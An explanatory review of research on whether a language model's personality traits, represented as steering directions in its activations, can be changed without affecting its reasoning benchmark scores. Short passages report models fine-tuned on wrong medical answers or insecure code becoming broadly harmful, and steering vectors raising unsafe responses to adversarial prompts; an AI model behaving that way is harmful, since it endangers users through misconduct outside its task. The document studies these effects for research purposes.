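# Can a language model's personality be separated from its reasoning ability, and does the answer change with scale?

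## How a personality trait becomes a direction inside a model

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. The companies that release these models train them to write in a particular character, usually that of a patient and helpful assistant. A user can change that character by asking the model to write as a pirate, and a developer can retrain the model to be warmer or more reserved. Researchers can also shift the numbers the model computes as it runs, moving them along a direction that corresponds to a trait such as extraversion.

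Suppose a model solves 80 out of 100 school mathematics problems, and someone then makes it more extraverted. Does it still solve 80, and are they the same 80? A trait and an ability are separable if changing either one leaves the other the same, within a stated margin, and entangled if changing one measurably changes the other. Some researchers expect them to be separable, so that a personality could be added or removed without affecting ability. Others expect character and competence to share mechanisms inside the model.

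### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table, then passes that list through a stack of layers. Much of this research relies on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, 28-layer open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works only on the current token (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

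Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to what is already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update as

h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the token's list of numbers after layer l, a(l) is the output of attention and f(l) the output of the MLP. After the last layer the model converts the list for the latest token into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts over.

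An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that computes nothing itself and keeps whatever one layer adds until a later layer removes it. A change made to the stream at layer 20 to alter personality is therefore available to every later layer, including any that do arithmetic.

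An activation has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Geometrically, it is an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed combination of increases and decreases across all the numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole space and adjusted the layers to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The individual numbers therefore have no special standing, so researchers look for a direction that corresponds to a trait such as extraversion, rather than a single number. That concepts correspond to directions is still an assumption, though a productive one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, lists it among the field's core hypotheses as the linear representation hypothesis.

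### Traits, types and personas

A persona is the character a model presents as a whole, such as the default Assistant or the pirate. A personality trait is a single tendency within that character, and it can be stronger or weaker. Most of the experiments on personality use traits from the Big Five, the standard psychological model, which places a person on five scales: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a working description of each end of each scale. For extraversion, the "outgoing" end is talkative, assertive and keen on company, while the "solitary" end is reserved, independent and introspective. Conscientiousness runs from "dependable" to "careless", openness from "inventive" to "consistent", agreeableness from "compassionate" to "self-interested", and neuroticism from "nervous" to "calm".

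The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) instead sorts people into 16 types by four either-or preferences: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. An INTJ, for example, is someone who scored as introverted, intuitive, thinking and judging. The type records which side of each scale a person falls on but not how far, so someone slightly introverted gets the same letter as someone extremely introverted. The "thinking" preference describes how people like to make decisions, not how well they reason.

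Feng and colleagues build whole personality profiles inside a model by adding up trait directions, each with its own multiplier. Someone could also extract a single direction for "INTJ" from a description of the type, but it would blend several traits in unknown proportions. If the model then got worse at mathematics, nobody could tell which trait was responsible.

### From a description to a direction

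Most recent work follows a method from a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, summarises in *Persona vectors* (2025). Chen and colleagues use the term "persona vector" for the direction of a single trait. Their main examples were evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making things up), in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Feng and colleagues later applied the same pipeline to both poles of each Big Five trait.

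The input is a trait's name and a description of it in ordinary language. From these, a strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a scoring guide. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a model receives before the conversation starts. In each pair, one prompt calls for the trait and the other calls for its absence. The questions give the model a chance to show the trait. Half of them are for building the direction, and the other half are for testing it.

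The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. A judge, usually OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-mini, scores how strongly each response expresses the trait, from 0 to 100. Researchers can use the scores to filter the responses, because a model does not always follow its prompt. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) combined 50 moral dilemmas with five altruistic and five selfish prefixes, for 500 combinations. They kept a pair of responses only when the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored below 50. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract an "evil" direction from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but the model refused to write the evil examples, so they had nothing to compare with the other responses.

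What remains is arithmetic. For each response, the researchers average the activations at a chosen layer over all the tokens of that response. They then average over the responses in each group and subtract one mean from the other:

v = mean(h | trait) − mean(h | no trait)

This is a difference of means, and v is the trait direction. Both groups of responses answer the same questions in the same language, so the subtraction cancels what they have in common and leaves every systematic difference, including those unrelated to the trait. If outgoing answers also tend to be longer, or to skip the working in a calculation, v will include some of that too.

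The researchers repeat the subtraction at several layers and keep the layer whose direction affects behaviour most. The effect varies considerably by layer. When Feng and colleagues applied directions from five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at equal strength, the average expression score across the ten poles was 50.5 at layer 5, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25.

A direction can also be used to measure a trait. The more an activation points along v, the more strongly the text should express the trait. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses directions this way, with neutral prompts as well as positive and negative ones, to estimate how strongly a model shows each of the Big Five traits.

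### Steering along the direction

To steer a model is to add a multiple of the direction to its activations while it generates text:

h' = h + αv

The number α is the steering coefficient. A positive α pushes the model toward the trait, and a negative α pushes it away. Steering does not change the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training.

Two dimensions are enough to see what happens. Say that three outgoing responses have the mean activations (5, 2), (4, 1) and (6, 3), and that three responses without the trait have (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The group means are (5, 2) and (1, 1), so

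v = (5, 2) − (1, 1) = (4, 1)

Now the model is in the middle of some new text and holds the activation h = (2, 3). With α = 0.5, steering gives

h' = (2, 3) + 0.5 × (4, 1) = (4, 3.5)

and with α = −0.5 it gives (0, 2.5). The first number has moved a lot and the second a little. Suppose, though, that a later layer uses the second number to carry out an addition. The push toward extraversion has just changed it from 3 to 3.5. Had v been (4, 0), at right angles to the axis that the addition depends on, that number would have stayed at 3, although a right angle at one layer does not settle what the layers above will do with the change.

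In the example, adding v once to the mean of the group without the trait, (1, 1), gives the mean of the outgoing group, (5, 2). Setting α = 1 therefore adds the average difference between the two kinds of response, and α = 3 adds three times that difference. This holds only when v keeps its original length. Some experimenters rescale their directions first, so a coefficient of 2 may not produce the same size of shift in two different papers.

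For the "outgoing" direction, Feng and colleagues report expression scores of 23.2 at α = −1, 45.4 with no steering, 85.0 at α = 1 and 97.7 at α = 2. Judges from Anthropic and Google gave nearly the same scores as GPT-4.1-mini, so the pattern does not depend on a single judge. Other traits changed much less. "Dependable" already scored 93.5 without steering and had little room to rise, while "self-interested" rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 at α = 2, a small increase that the paper attributes to safety training. If steering barely changes a trait, a null result on a mathematics test is weak evidence that the trait can be separated from reasoning ability.

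These scores describe only how a text sounds. To test behavior, Sun and Zhang had the steered model play economic games. In the Dictator Game, where the model decides how much of $100 to give away, it gave $15 on average without steering and as much as $55 when steered toward altruism with a coefficient of 3. So the altruism direction changed decisions as well as wording. But when the model was steered toward forgiveness, the judge rated its responses as more forgiving while its choices in several games became less forgiving. Steering away from altruism was also unreliable, since coefficients below −2 raised the model's offers in some games. Sun and Zhang suspect that altruism and selfishness are not opposite ends of one line.

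Strong steering damages the text. At the extremes of the coefficient range from −5 to 5, the same model gave reasons that did not match its choices and sometimes slipped from English into Chinese. This is roughly what we would expect from the yardstick above, since such coefficients push the activations far beyond those in the responses that defined the direction.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

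Steering is one of three ways to give a model a trait, along with prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting changes only the input, for example by adding "you are outgoing and talkative". Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on examples. Fine-tuning a model to have a chosen persona is usually called character training, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as the main way leading companies shape their models' default personalities.

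One of Lambert's examples shows that a model's tone can change a lot while the substance of its answer stays the same. Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to be sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic, then asked each one where to buy steroids. All of them declined, but the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one wrote of rivers that carve stone.

Findings differ on which method instils a trait best. Lambert cites work in which fine-tuning was more robust than prompting and also outperformed steering. Feng and colleagues found almost no gap between steering and fine-tuning when they tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on PersonalityBench, a set of about 90 situational questions per Big Five trait. Steering averaged 9.60 and fine-tuning 9.61, compared with 8.39 for a prompt with a single adjective and 9.43 for a prompt with a fuller description of the trait.

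For separability, the differences in mechanism matter more than the ranking. A prompt works through the model's ordinary reading of instructions, and the model may well not apply the instruction when it reaches an equation. Steering in its standard form adds the same αv at every token, whether the model is writing a greeting or doing long division, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can lower scores on a test of general knowledge. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model may also use for other things, and the effect persists after training. A model could keep its mathematical ability under one method and lose some of it under another, so a result for prompting is weak evidence about steering, and a result for either is weak evidence about fine-tuning.

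### What counts as reasoning ability

In most of this literature, "reasoning ability" means a score on a capability benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Six benchmarks come up repeatedly.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What the score mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer four-option questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects | Knowledge, with some reasoning |
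| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder questions with up to ten options, more of which take several steps | Knowledge and reasoning together |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school mathematics word problems | Multi-step reasoning with simple arithmetic |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | Complete 23 kinds of task, such as tracking shuffled objects or evaluating logical expressions | Mostly reasoning |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Expert knowledge and reasoning |
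| IFEval | Obey instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas | Instruction-following |

MMLU scores need particular care because papers often use them alone to show that steering or training left a model's abilities intact. Lambert gives sample questions in MMLU's style. One asks which theorem guarantees that a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a maximum and a minimum, which a model can answer without reasoning if it remembers the name of the extreme value theorem. Another asks for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, which takes a short calculation or a good memory. A steered model could therefore keep its MMLU score through recall while getting worse at long derivations. IFEval can mislead in the opposite direction, because a chattier model that exceeds a word limit loses points even if it is no worse at mathematics.

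The scoring method also matters, and Lambert describes two for multiple-choice questions. The examiner can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D, with no written reasoning, or can let the model write out its working and then look for the final letter. Any harm from steering has to show up in a single prediction with the first method but can build up over hundreds of tokens with the second.

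Scores also vary between runs with the same set-up. Lambert reports that the team that built the fully open model Olmo 3 found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of its evaluations. A one-point fall measured once after steering could therefore be noise, and a claim that personality and reasoning are separable to within half a point needs repeated runs.

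## The case that personality is separate from reasoning

*The Geometry of Persona* (Wang, 2025) argues that developers who train a personality into a language model make a category error, because they treat personality as knowledge the model must memorise rather than a state they can activate. On this view, a model trained on enough fiction already contains characters such as the villain and the kindly nurse. Developers only need to select one, which should leave the model's reasoning ability unchanged. Wang calls the personality the model's "soul" and its reasoning circuits the "brain", and describes personality as a plug-in that developers can mathematically add or remove.

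The argument starts with the claim that steering would avoid the problems of fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow body of text, such as pirate talk, gives it a style but reduces some of its problem-solving ability, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Prompting doesn't change the weights, but Wang argues that the instruction has less effect in long conversations as later text dilutes it.

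This argument has a gap, though, because the model also reasons with the activations that steering changes. Steering a trait leaves reasoning unaffected only if the trait corresponds to a direction and the computations behind reasoning don't depend on the activations' position along that direction. Almost all the evidence for separation concerns only the first condition.

### The linear representation hypothesis

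The claim that traits are directions is one case of the linear representation hypothesis, which covers concepts in general. Wang takes the idea partly from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which applied methods based on it to honesty, power-seeking and other safety problems.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that people mean at least three things when they say a model represents concepts linearly. The first is that the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", so that a single direction represents gender. The second is that a linear formula, called a probe, can read a concept from the model's activations. The third is that adding a suitable vector changes one concept and leaves the others alone. Only the third claim, if it holds for personality,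 would mean that a model's personality can be changed without affecting its reasoning.

Park and colleagues proved a version of this claim. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Adding the vector for one such concept changes the odds of that concept in the next word but not the odds of the other. This is close to what Wang needs, but it follows largely from the definition of the vector, because a direction counts as representing a concept only if moving along it leaves every causally separable concept unchanged. The proof also covers only the last layer, so it does not show what happens when a vector is added in the middle of the network.

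Personality and correctness look causally separable in text, since a writer can give a right or wrong answer in either a cheerful or a solemn tone. Only experiments on a particular model can show whether it computes the two separately.

A vector that measures a concept well may be a poor one to steer with. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, even though software stores both as lists of the same length. Suppose extraversion raises both numbers of a two-number activation equally, while the topic of conversation changes only the second. The best probe for extraversion is (1, 0), which ignores the second number because the topic also affects it. But extraversion shifts the activation by (1, 1), so steering with the probe changes only the first number.

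*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the concepts a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The evidence it reviews counts against the strong form. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and several models represent the numbers they add on a spiral. A model that adds numbers this way may have no single "arithmetic direction" for a personality trait to be orthogonal to. Personas may not be linear either, and *PersonaManifold* (2026) argues that their geometry is curved.

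By contrast, almost nothing could refute the weak form. If a concept turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that the weak form only claims that some concepts are. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to name the model, layer, concept and test inputs for every claim, and to specify whether the model uses the information or it is only present in the activations. The choice of concept can matter a great deal. In a model trained on the board game Othello, probes for black and white pieces scored only 62 to 75%, while probes for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99%. The Big Five traits come from human psychology, and a model may well represent personality along different dimensions.

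The weak form has some theoretical support. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified model of language to show that next-word prediction and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, together promote linear representations. But Lee and colleagues note that proofs of this kind apply to the last layer, whereas in experiments, the directions are usually clearest and steering most effective in the middle layers. They list this mismatch as an open problem.

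### How the Soul Engine works

Wang built a system called the Soul Engine on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion weights, 24 layers and activations of 896 numbers. Its dataset, SoulBench, has a collection of sentences for each character. The aim is to capture how a character talks rather than what the character talks about, and a system always given the same passages might learn to recognise the Joker from the word "Batman". Wang therefore joins three sentences drawn at random from a character's collection each time. A collection of 100 sentences yields 161,700 different triples, and what they have in common should be the character's voice. Another language model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, also gave each character five Big Five scores between 0 and 1, based on a profile of the character.

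The language model processes the three sentences, and its final layer outputs 896 numbers. Two small add-ons, called heads, take these numbers as input. The identity head is a two-layer network that compresses them to 256 numbers, which should be similar for texts by the same character. The psychometric head is a linear probe with five outputs, one for each trait.

Training reduces a loss with three parts:

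L = L(InfoNCE) + λ1 · L(MSE) + λ2 · L(Orth)

The multipliers λ1 and λ2 set how much the second and third parts count. InfoNCE trains the identity head to take one text and find another by the same character in a batch of 16. Its loss falls as the matching pair becomes more alike than the mismatched pairs. The MSE part is the squared difference between the predicted trait scores and Doubao's.

The orthogonality part is

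L(Orth) = ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where the columns of W are the five trait directions in the psychometric head. WᵀW is a five-by-five table of their inner products, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The loss is zero only when all five directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. With just two directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the inner product is 0.6. It appears twice in the table, so the loss is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Turning the direction (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1) would bring the loss to zero.

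To steer, Wang takes the difference of means between a target character, such as a villain, and neutral text, rescales it to length 1 and adds a multiple of it:

h' = h + α · v/‖v‖

The coefficient α is therefore the length of the push.

### The Soul Engine's claims and its measurements

Wang claims that personality representations are "largely orthogonal to reasoning vectors" and that steering causes negligible loss on benchmarks of general intelligence. The experiments support neither claim. Wang extracts no reasoning vector to compare with the personality representations, and reports no scores on MMLU, GSM8K or any other test of ability.

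The orthogonality condition in the loss applies only among the five trait outputs, so it might keep neuroticism separate from openness, but it doesn't affect whether either is separate from reasoning. Wang also imposed this condition during training, so finding orthogonality afterwards would reveal little about how the original model represents personality. Wang does not report the angles between the five directions at the end of training. The condition also does not constrain the steering vector, which is a difference between average activations and can point anywhere in the 896-dimensional space. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that even making the steering vectors orthogonal before combining them left some interference between traits.

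Wang offers as visual evidence a t-SNE plot of 1,000 texts, coloured by openness, in which the colour changes gradually across the page. t-SNE flattens high-dimensional data so that close neighbours stay close. It does not preserve angles, so a t-SNE plot cannot show that two directions are orthogonal. This plot also contains no data on reasoning. We would expect the gradual change in colour because the system learned to predict openness, which should place texts with similar openness scores near each other.

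The main numerical result is a mean squared error of 0.0113 in predicting the trait scores, which Wang equates with about 99% accuracy. Taking the square root gives a typical error of about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. How good that is depends on how much the scores vary, which the paper does not report. The probe would explain about 72% of the variation if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, but only about 22% if it were 0.12.

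There are other reasons to be careful with this number. The scores are another model's ratings of fictional characters, although Wang calls them psychological ground truth. Every text by one character has the same five scores, so the system could do well by recognising characters it had seen in training, and it is unclear whether the test characters were new. Wang also cites an error below 0.01 as evidence of precise control over behaviour, but the reported error is slightly above 0.01 and measures how well the probe predicts a text's scores, not how well steering changes the text.

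In the one steering experiment, Wang applied a "villain" vector at different layers and strengths and scored the output for villainy and for "sanity", meaning coherence. Layers 14 to 16 worked best, with a strength of 6 to 8, although Wang elsewhere places personality in layers 18 to 24. Steering in early layers had little effect on the character, and steering in late layers tended to disrupt the syntax. So there seems to be a range of settings in which even a very small model can sound like a villain and still write coherently. But coherence doesn't show that reasoning is intact, because a model can write coherent sentences while getting every step of a calculation wrong.

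Wang also fine-tuned the last four layers of the base model and froze only the first 20, although the paper describes the model as frozen. If the steered model produces its text through those four layers, it has had a milder version of the fine-tuning that Wang blames for damaging reasoning, and only a benchmark could show whether it did any damage. Wang acknowledges that the separation is unproven in models with 70 billion weights or more, but predicts that it will become clearer with size.

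### Adding and subtracting traits

PERSONA, a system from Feng and colleagues, provides much better evidence that traits behave like directions. They describe its ten vectors, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as approximately orthogonal, although some pairs are strongly correlated. If the vectors represent traits, arithmetic on them should change behaviour predictably.

To test the steering, the team adapted the BFI-44, a standard 44-item personality questionnaire. A model's description of itself is a poor guide to how it acts, so they had GPT-4o turn each item into a situation, such as preparing for a job interview the next morning. GPT-4.1-mini then graded the steered model's answers from 1 to 5. For most traits, the correlation between the steering coefficient and the trait score exceeded 0.9. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors produced high scores for both extraversion and agreeableness,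 while subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

The effects also added up numerically. On the 100-point expression scale, "inventive" scored 88.4 alone and 87.9 with both vectors active, while "nervous" scored 45.6 alone and 44.8 with both. The side effects were additive too. The model's carelessness score was 2.8 without steering. "Inventive" raised it by 0.7 and "nervous" by 7.7, and the two together brought it to 11.2, the sum of the baseline and both increases.

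Feng and colleagues then tested whether changing one trait disturbs another. They held the "outgoing" coefficient at 1 and moved "compassionate" from −1 to 2. At layer 20, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. Four neighbouring layers showed the same pattern. They call this causal independence, which is fair for these two traits, but they ran this experiment on only one of the ten possible pairs of Big Five traits. The experiment also compares two traits, while the dispute is about a trait and an ability.

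Giving the models a personality appeared to do little or no harm to their accuracy on two general benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA. MMLU accuracy went from 0.71 to 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.66 to 0.67 for a smaller Qwen model, and stayed at 0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by two or three points for the Qwen models and did not change for Llama.

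However, the system hardly steered the model on MMLU. For these tests the team used PERSONA-FLOW, a version in which the model reads the input and predicts a coefficient from −2 to 2 for how much of each trait the situation calls for. The system ignores coefficients with an absolute value below 0.5. On MMLU the predicted coefficients were close to zero, so the experiment mostly compared the model with itself. This is useful to a developer who wants a personality that switches off for exam questions, but it doesn't show how a strongly outgoing model would score on them.

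PERSONA-FLOW was more active in a test with 800 turns of dialogue. The steered Qwen2.5-7B won 83.4% of comparisons with the unsteered model overall, but only 61.4% on the depth and relevance of the content. For Mistral's Ministral-8B, the figures were 73.2% and 48.0%. Steering therefore improved the character much more than the substance, which it did not obviously harm. These dialogues had no right answers, so they do not test reasoning.

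Another experiment by Feng and colleagues gives a reason to expect side effects from steering. With the coefficient fixed at 1, they measured how often the model responded unsafely to adversarial prompts. The rate was 25.3% without steering, 29.8% with the "inventive" vector and 20.5% with the "consistent" vector, though neither trait's description includes anything about safety. A vector that changes how readily a model refuses could plausibly also change how it approaches a mathematics problem, but the team did not test this.

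### Reading the Big Five from Llama 3.3 70B

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for trait directions in Llama 3.3 70B, a model 140 times the size of the one behind the Soul Engine. They chose 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and had the model answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each one, with a short explanation for every answer. The answers gave each character five scores, and the explanations served as a description. They then gave the model these descriptions along with ten ordinary questions and recorded its activations. For each trait at each layer, they fitted a linear regression:

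s = wᵀa + b

Here s is a trait score, a is the average activation for all characters with that score, b is a constant and w is the trait direction. This method uses the full range of scores, while a difference of means uses only two groups.

The five directions were nearly orthogonal. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are often nearly orthogonal by chance, and *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work that found Big Five steering directions to be geometrically dependent. The regressions could also overfit. Each trait has ten items with five possible answers each, so a regression has at most 41 different scores and 41 averaged points to fit. With thousands of dimensions, it can fit 41 points perfectly even when there is no real trend.

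In a more convincing test on new material, Frising and Balcells gave the model adjectives that describe one end or the other of each trait. The directions separated the two sets cleanly, especially in the middle and late layers. So a linear probe can read information about the Big Five from a large model's activations.

Steering with the same directions was less successful. In one task, the model chose five statements about itself from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. As the steering coefficient changed, its choices moved from one set to the other. The usable range was narrow, since coefficients beyond ±0.4 produced gibberish. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect at any strength tested. Steering changed open-ended answers little, even without such a description.

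This result counts against Wang's description of steering as deterministic and prompts as fragile, because the prompt overrode the steering completely. The choice of vector may be part of the reason. Frising and Balcells steered with w, a probe, and Yao and colleagues give grounds to think that a good probe can be a bad steering vector. Frising and Balcells also added w only at the final token of the prompt, whereas PERSONA steers throughout the response. They themselves suggest that a trait may occupy several dimensions or may not be linear at all. Whatever the cause, a clean geometric representation of a trait does not guarantee control over it. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) reports a similar result across 50 behaviours, where measures of how well the vectors separate did not predict whether steering would succeed.

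Frising and Balcells did not run a reasoning benchmark. Their open-ended prompts included some factual questions, such as naming the primary colours, but steering had too little effect on those answers for them to count as evidence.

Their questionnaire also shows how hard it is to define personality separately from reasoning ability. At least three of its ten openness items concern ability: having a rich vocabulary, struggling with abstract ideas and understanding things quickly. A character can therefore score high on openness partly by being clever, and a direction fitted to those scores may partly reflect the ability an experimenter would want to hold fixed.

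## The case that character is part of how a model reasons

The questionnaire that Frising and Balcells used counts some abilities as part of a trait. Critics who doubt that personality can be separated from reasoning expect the same overlap inside the models. They think the character a model writes as affects which steps it takes on a problem, whether it checks them and how good an answer must be before it stops, so changing the character would also change the reasoning.

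### Answering as well as the character would

A language model gets most of its abilities by learning to predict text that people wrote. It needs the rules of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and some representation of a man's ambitions to continue a story in which a former colleague asks him for a reference for the job he secretly wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) base a theory of AI assistants on this in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, teaches a model to simulate a wide range of characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains. The theory has some support from a direction inside the models, called the Assistant Axis, that exists even before the later training.

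The characters a model can imitate differ in ability as well as tone. The most likely continuation of a struggling pupil's homework contains mistakes, so a model that imitates the pupil well should make mistakes even when it could produce the right answer. On this account, the model's own ability limits how good an answer can be, and the character determines how far the answer falls short of that limit.

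Some mistakes don't come from the character, though. When someone in a story claims that water boils at 50°C, the author may have written the error on purpose or may not know the right temperature. Marks and colleagues attribute a model's failure to count the R's in "strawberry" to the second cause, a lack of knowledge that changing the character would not fix.

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence of the reverse influence, in which the answers a model is trained to give change its character. Models fine-tuned to give wrong answers to medical questions behaved harmfully in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain that a malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a helpful one to give such answers, so the training shifts the model toward that kind of character. Experiments with insecure computer code support this explanation. Training on the code made models broadly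 harmful, but the effect disappeared when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. The flawed code was essentially the same in both cases, so the change in character depended on what the flaws implied about the code's author.

Their other example is weaker evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning appears to be worse when it does. But the model may express panic because it is already stuck.

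### What happens when a prompt assigns a character

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava et al., 2023) was an early large test of whether an assigned character changes a model's accuracy. The researchers prompted ChatGPT-3.5 to answer 24 sets of questions, 22 of them from MMLU, as each of 19 personas defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics. These attributes are irrelevant to subjects such as chemistry and history, but the model's accuracy as "a physically-disabled person" was on average 33% lower, in relative terms, than as "an able-bodied person". As "a Religious person", it lost 69% of its accuracy on college chemistry compared with a plain "Human" persona. When asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, the model answered that there was no connection.

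These drops overstate the damage to reasoning. One of the three instructions that Gupta and colleagues used told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which encourages it to underperform. In 58% of the errors for the physically disabled persona, the model declined to answer and cited the disability, which does not show that it couldn't solve the problem. The remaining errors were wrong answers, some of which the model would have given without any persona. The bias was also less common in GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model of the time, where it affected 42% of the personas instead of 80%.

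The experiment nevertheless narrows the imitation argument. The model was reproducing a stereotype of disabled or religious people, not answering as well as they would. The argument therefore supports, at most, the prediction that a model playing a character will answer as well as its training text suggests that character would.

If imitation is the main cause, accuracy should rise with a character's qualifications. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine open models and 27 tasks, including GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and competition mathematics. The personas included six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate. Each step up added 0.7 percentage points to accuracy on average, or about 3.5 points from the lowest level to the highest. Each step in specialisation, for example from an expert in mathematics to an expert in abstract algebra, added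 0.8 points. Each step from an unrelated field toward the right one added 0.2 points.

The effects are in the direction that imitation predicts, but they are small compared with the effects of details that should not matter. Telling a model its name or favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found significant effects of such details in 14 to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model. Their measure exaggerates the typical effect because it takes the worst of twelve names or six colours. Still, imitation does not explain why a favourite colour would affect accuracy. Some of the apparent influence of character must be sensitivity to any extra words in the prompt, and an experiment cannot separate the two without irrelevant personas as a control.

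Expert personas are another problem for the imitation argument. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports, from tests on six models, that telling a model it was an expert lowered its MMLU accuracy in all four subject groups. A model that imitates an expert well should not get more facts wrong. The same kind of prompt improved open-ended answers in five of eight categories, including reasoning, so the effect also depends on whether the test is multiple-choice or open-ended.

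Giving a model an identity can have a tiny effect on its answers when it only chooses a letter, without writing out its reasoning. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) tested this by measuring the probability a model gave to the correct answer under 16 identities. When the prompt cast the model as a student described in negative terms, that probability was lower by an average of 0.27 percentage points, a statistically clear difference.

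Most of these personas are demographic groups or occupations, but the dispute is about personality. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) examines Big Five traits and finds that, in small open models, personas often impair mathematics and complex reasoning while improving instruction-following. These results may not carry over to other models. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how 57 persona attributes shifted models' answers to questions about opinions, decisions and social situations. The shifts measured in one model usually did little to improve predictions about another, and they were often worth re-estimating when the prompt was reworded.

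### Traits that describe competent work

For some traits, the link between character and competence may come from what the trait words mean, rather than from imitation during training. "Conscientious" partly means checking one's work, and "methodical" partly means planning. If a model steered to be careless still planned each solution, checked every line and corrected its slips, we would say that the steering had failed. "Cheerful" has no such connection to reasoning, because a cheerful proof and a gloomy one can contain the same steps.

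A trait direction can therefore include part of a model's reasoning. Suppose a researcher collects answers from a dependable character and a careless one, and 80% of the dependable character's answers include a check of the result, compared with 30% of the careless character's. The difference between the two groups' mean activations will then include whatever accompanies checking. If the researcher subtracts this direction while the model does arithmetic, the model may check less and make more mistakes. That lower score would not reveal an unexpected connection between personality and reasoning, because the direction labeled as a trait already included part of the reasoning.

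Conscientiousness therefore can't be fully separated from reasoning, at least on tasks where checking helps. How much accuracy depends on conscientiousness is still an empirical question, because a model can check its work diligently and be wrong every time, and checking adds little when a question only requires recalling a name. The argument also doesn't extend to all of the Big Five. Being talkative and sociable isn't part of solving an equation, so if steering a model toward extraversion lowered its mathematics score, that would be an empirical finding about the model.

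### Correlations between traits and ability in people

In *Personality and Intelligence*, Anglim and colleagues (2022) combined many studies that measured personality and cognitive ability in the same people, and found modest correlations between the two. A correlation of 0.2, for example, would mean that a trait accounts for 4% of the variation in ability (0.2² = 0.04).

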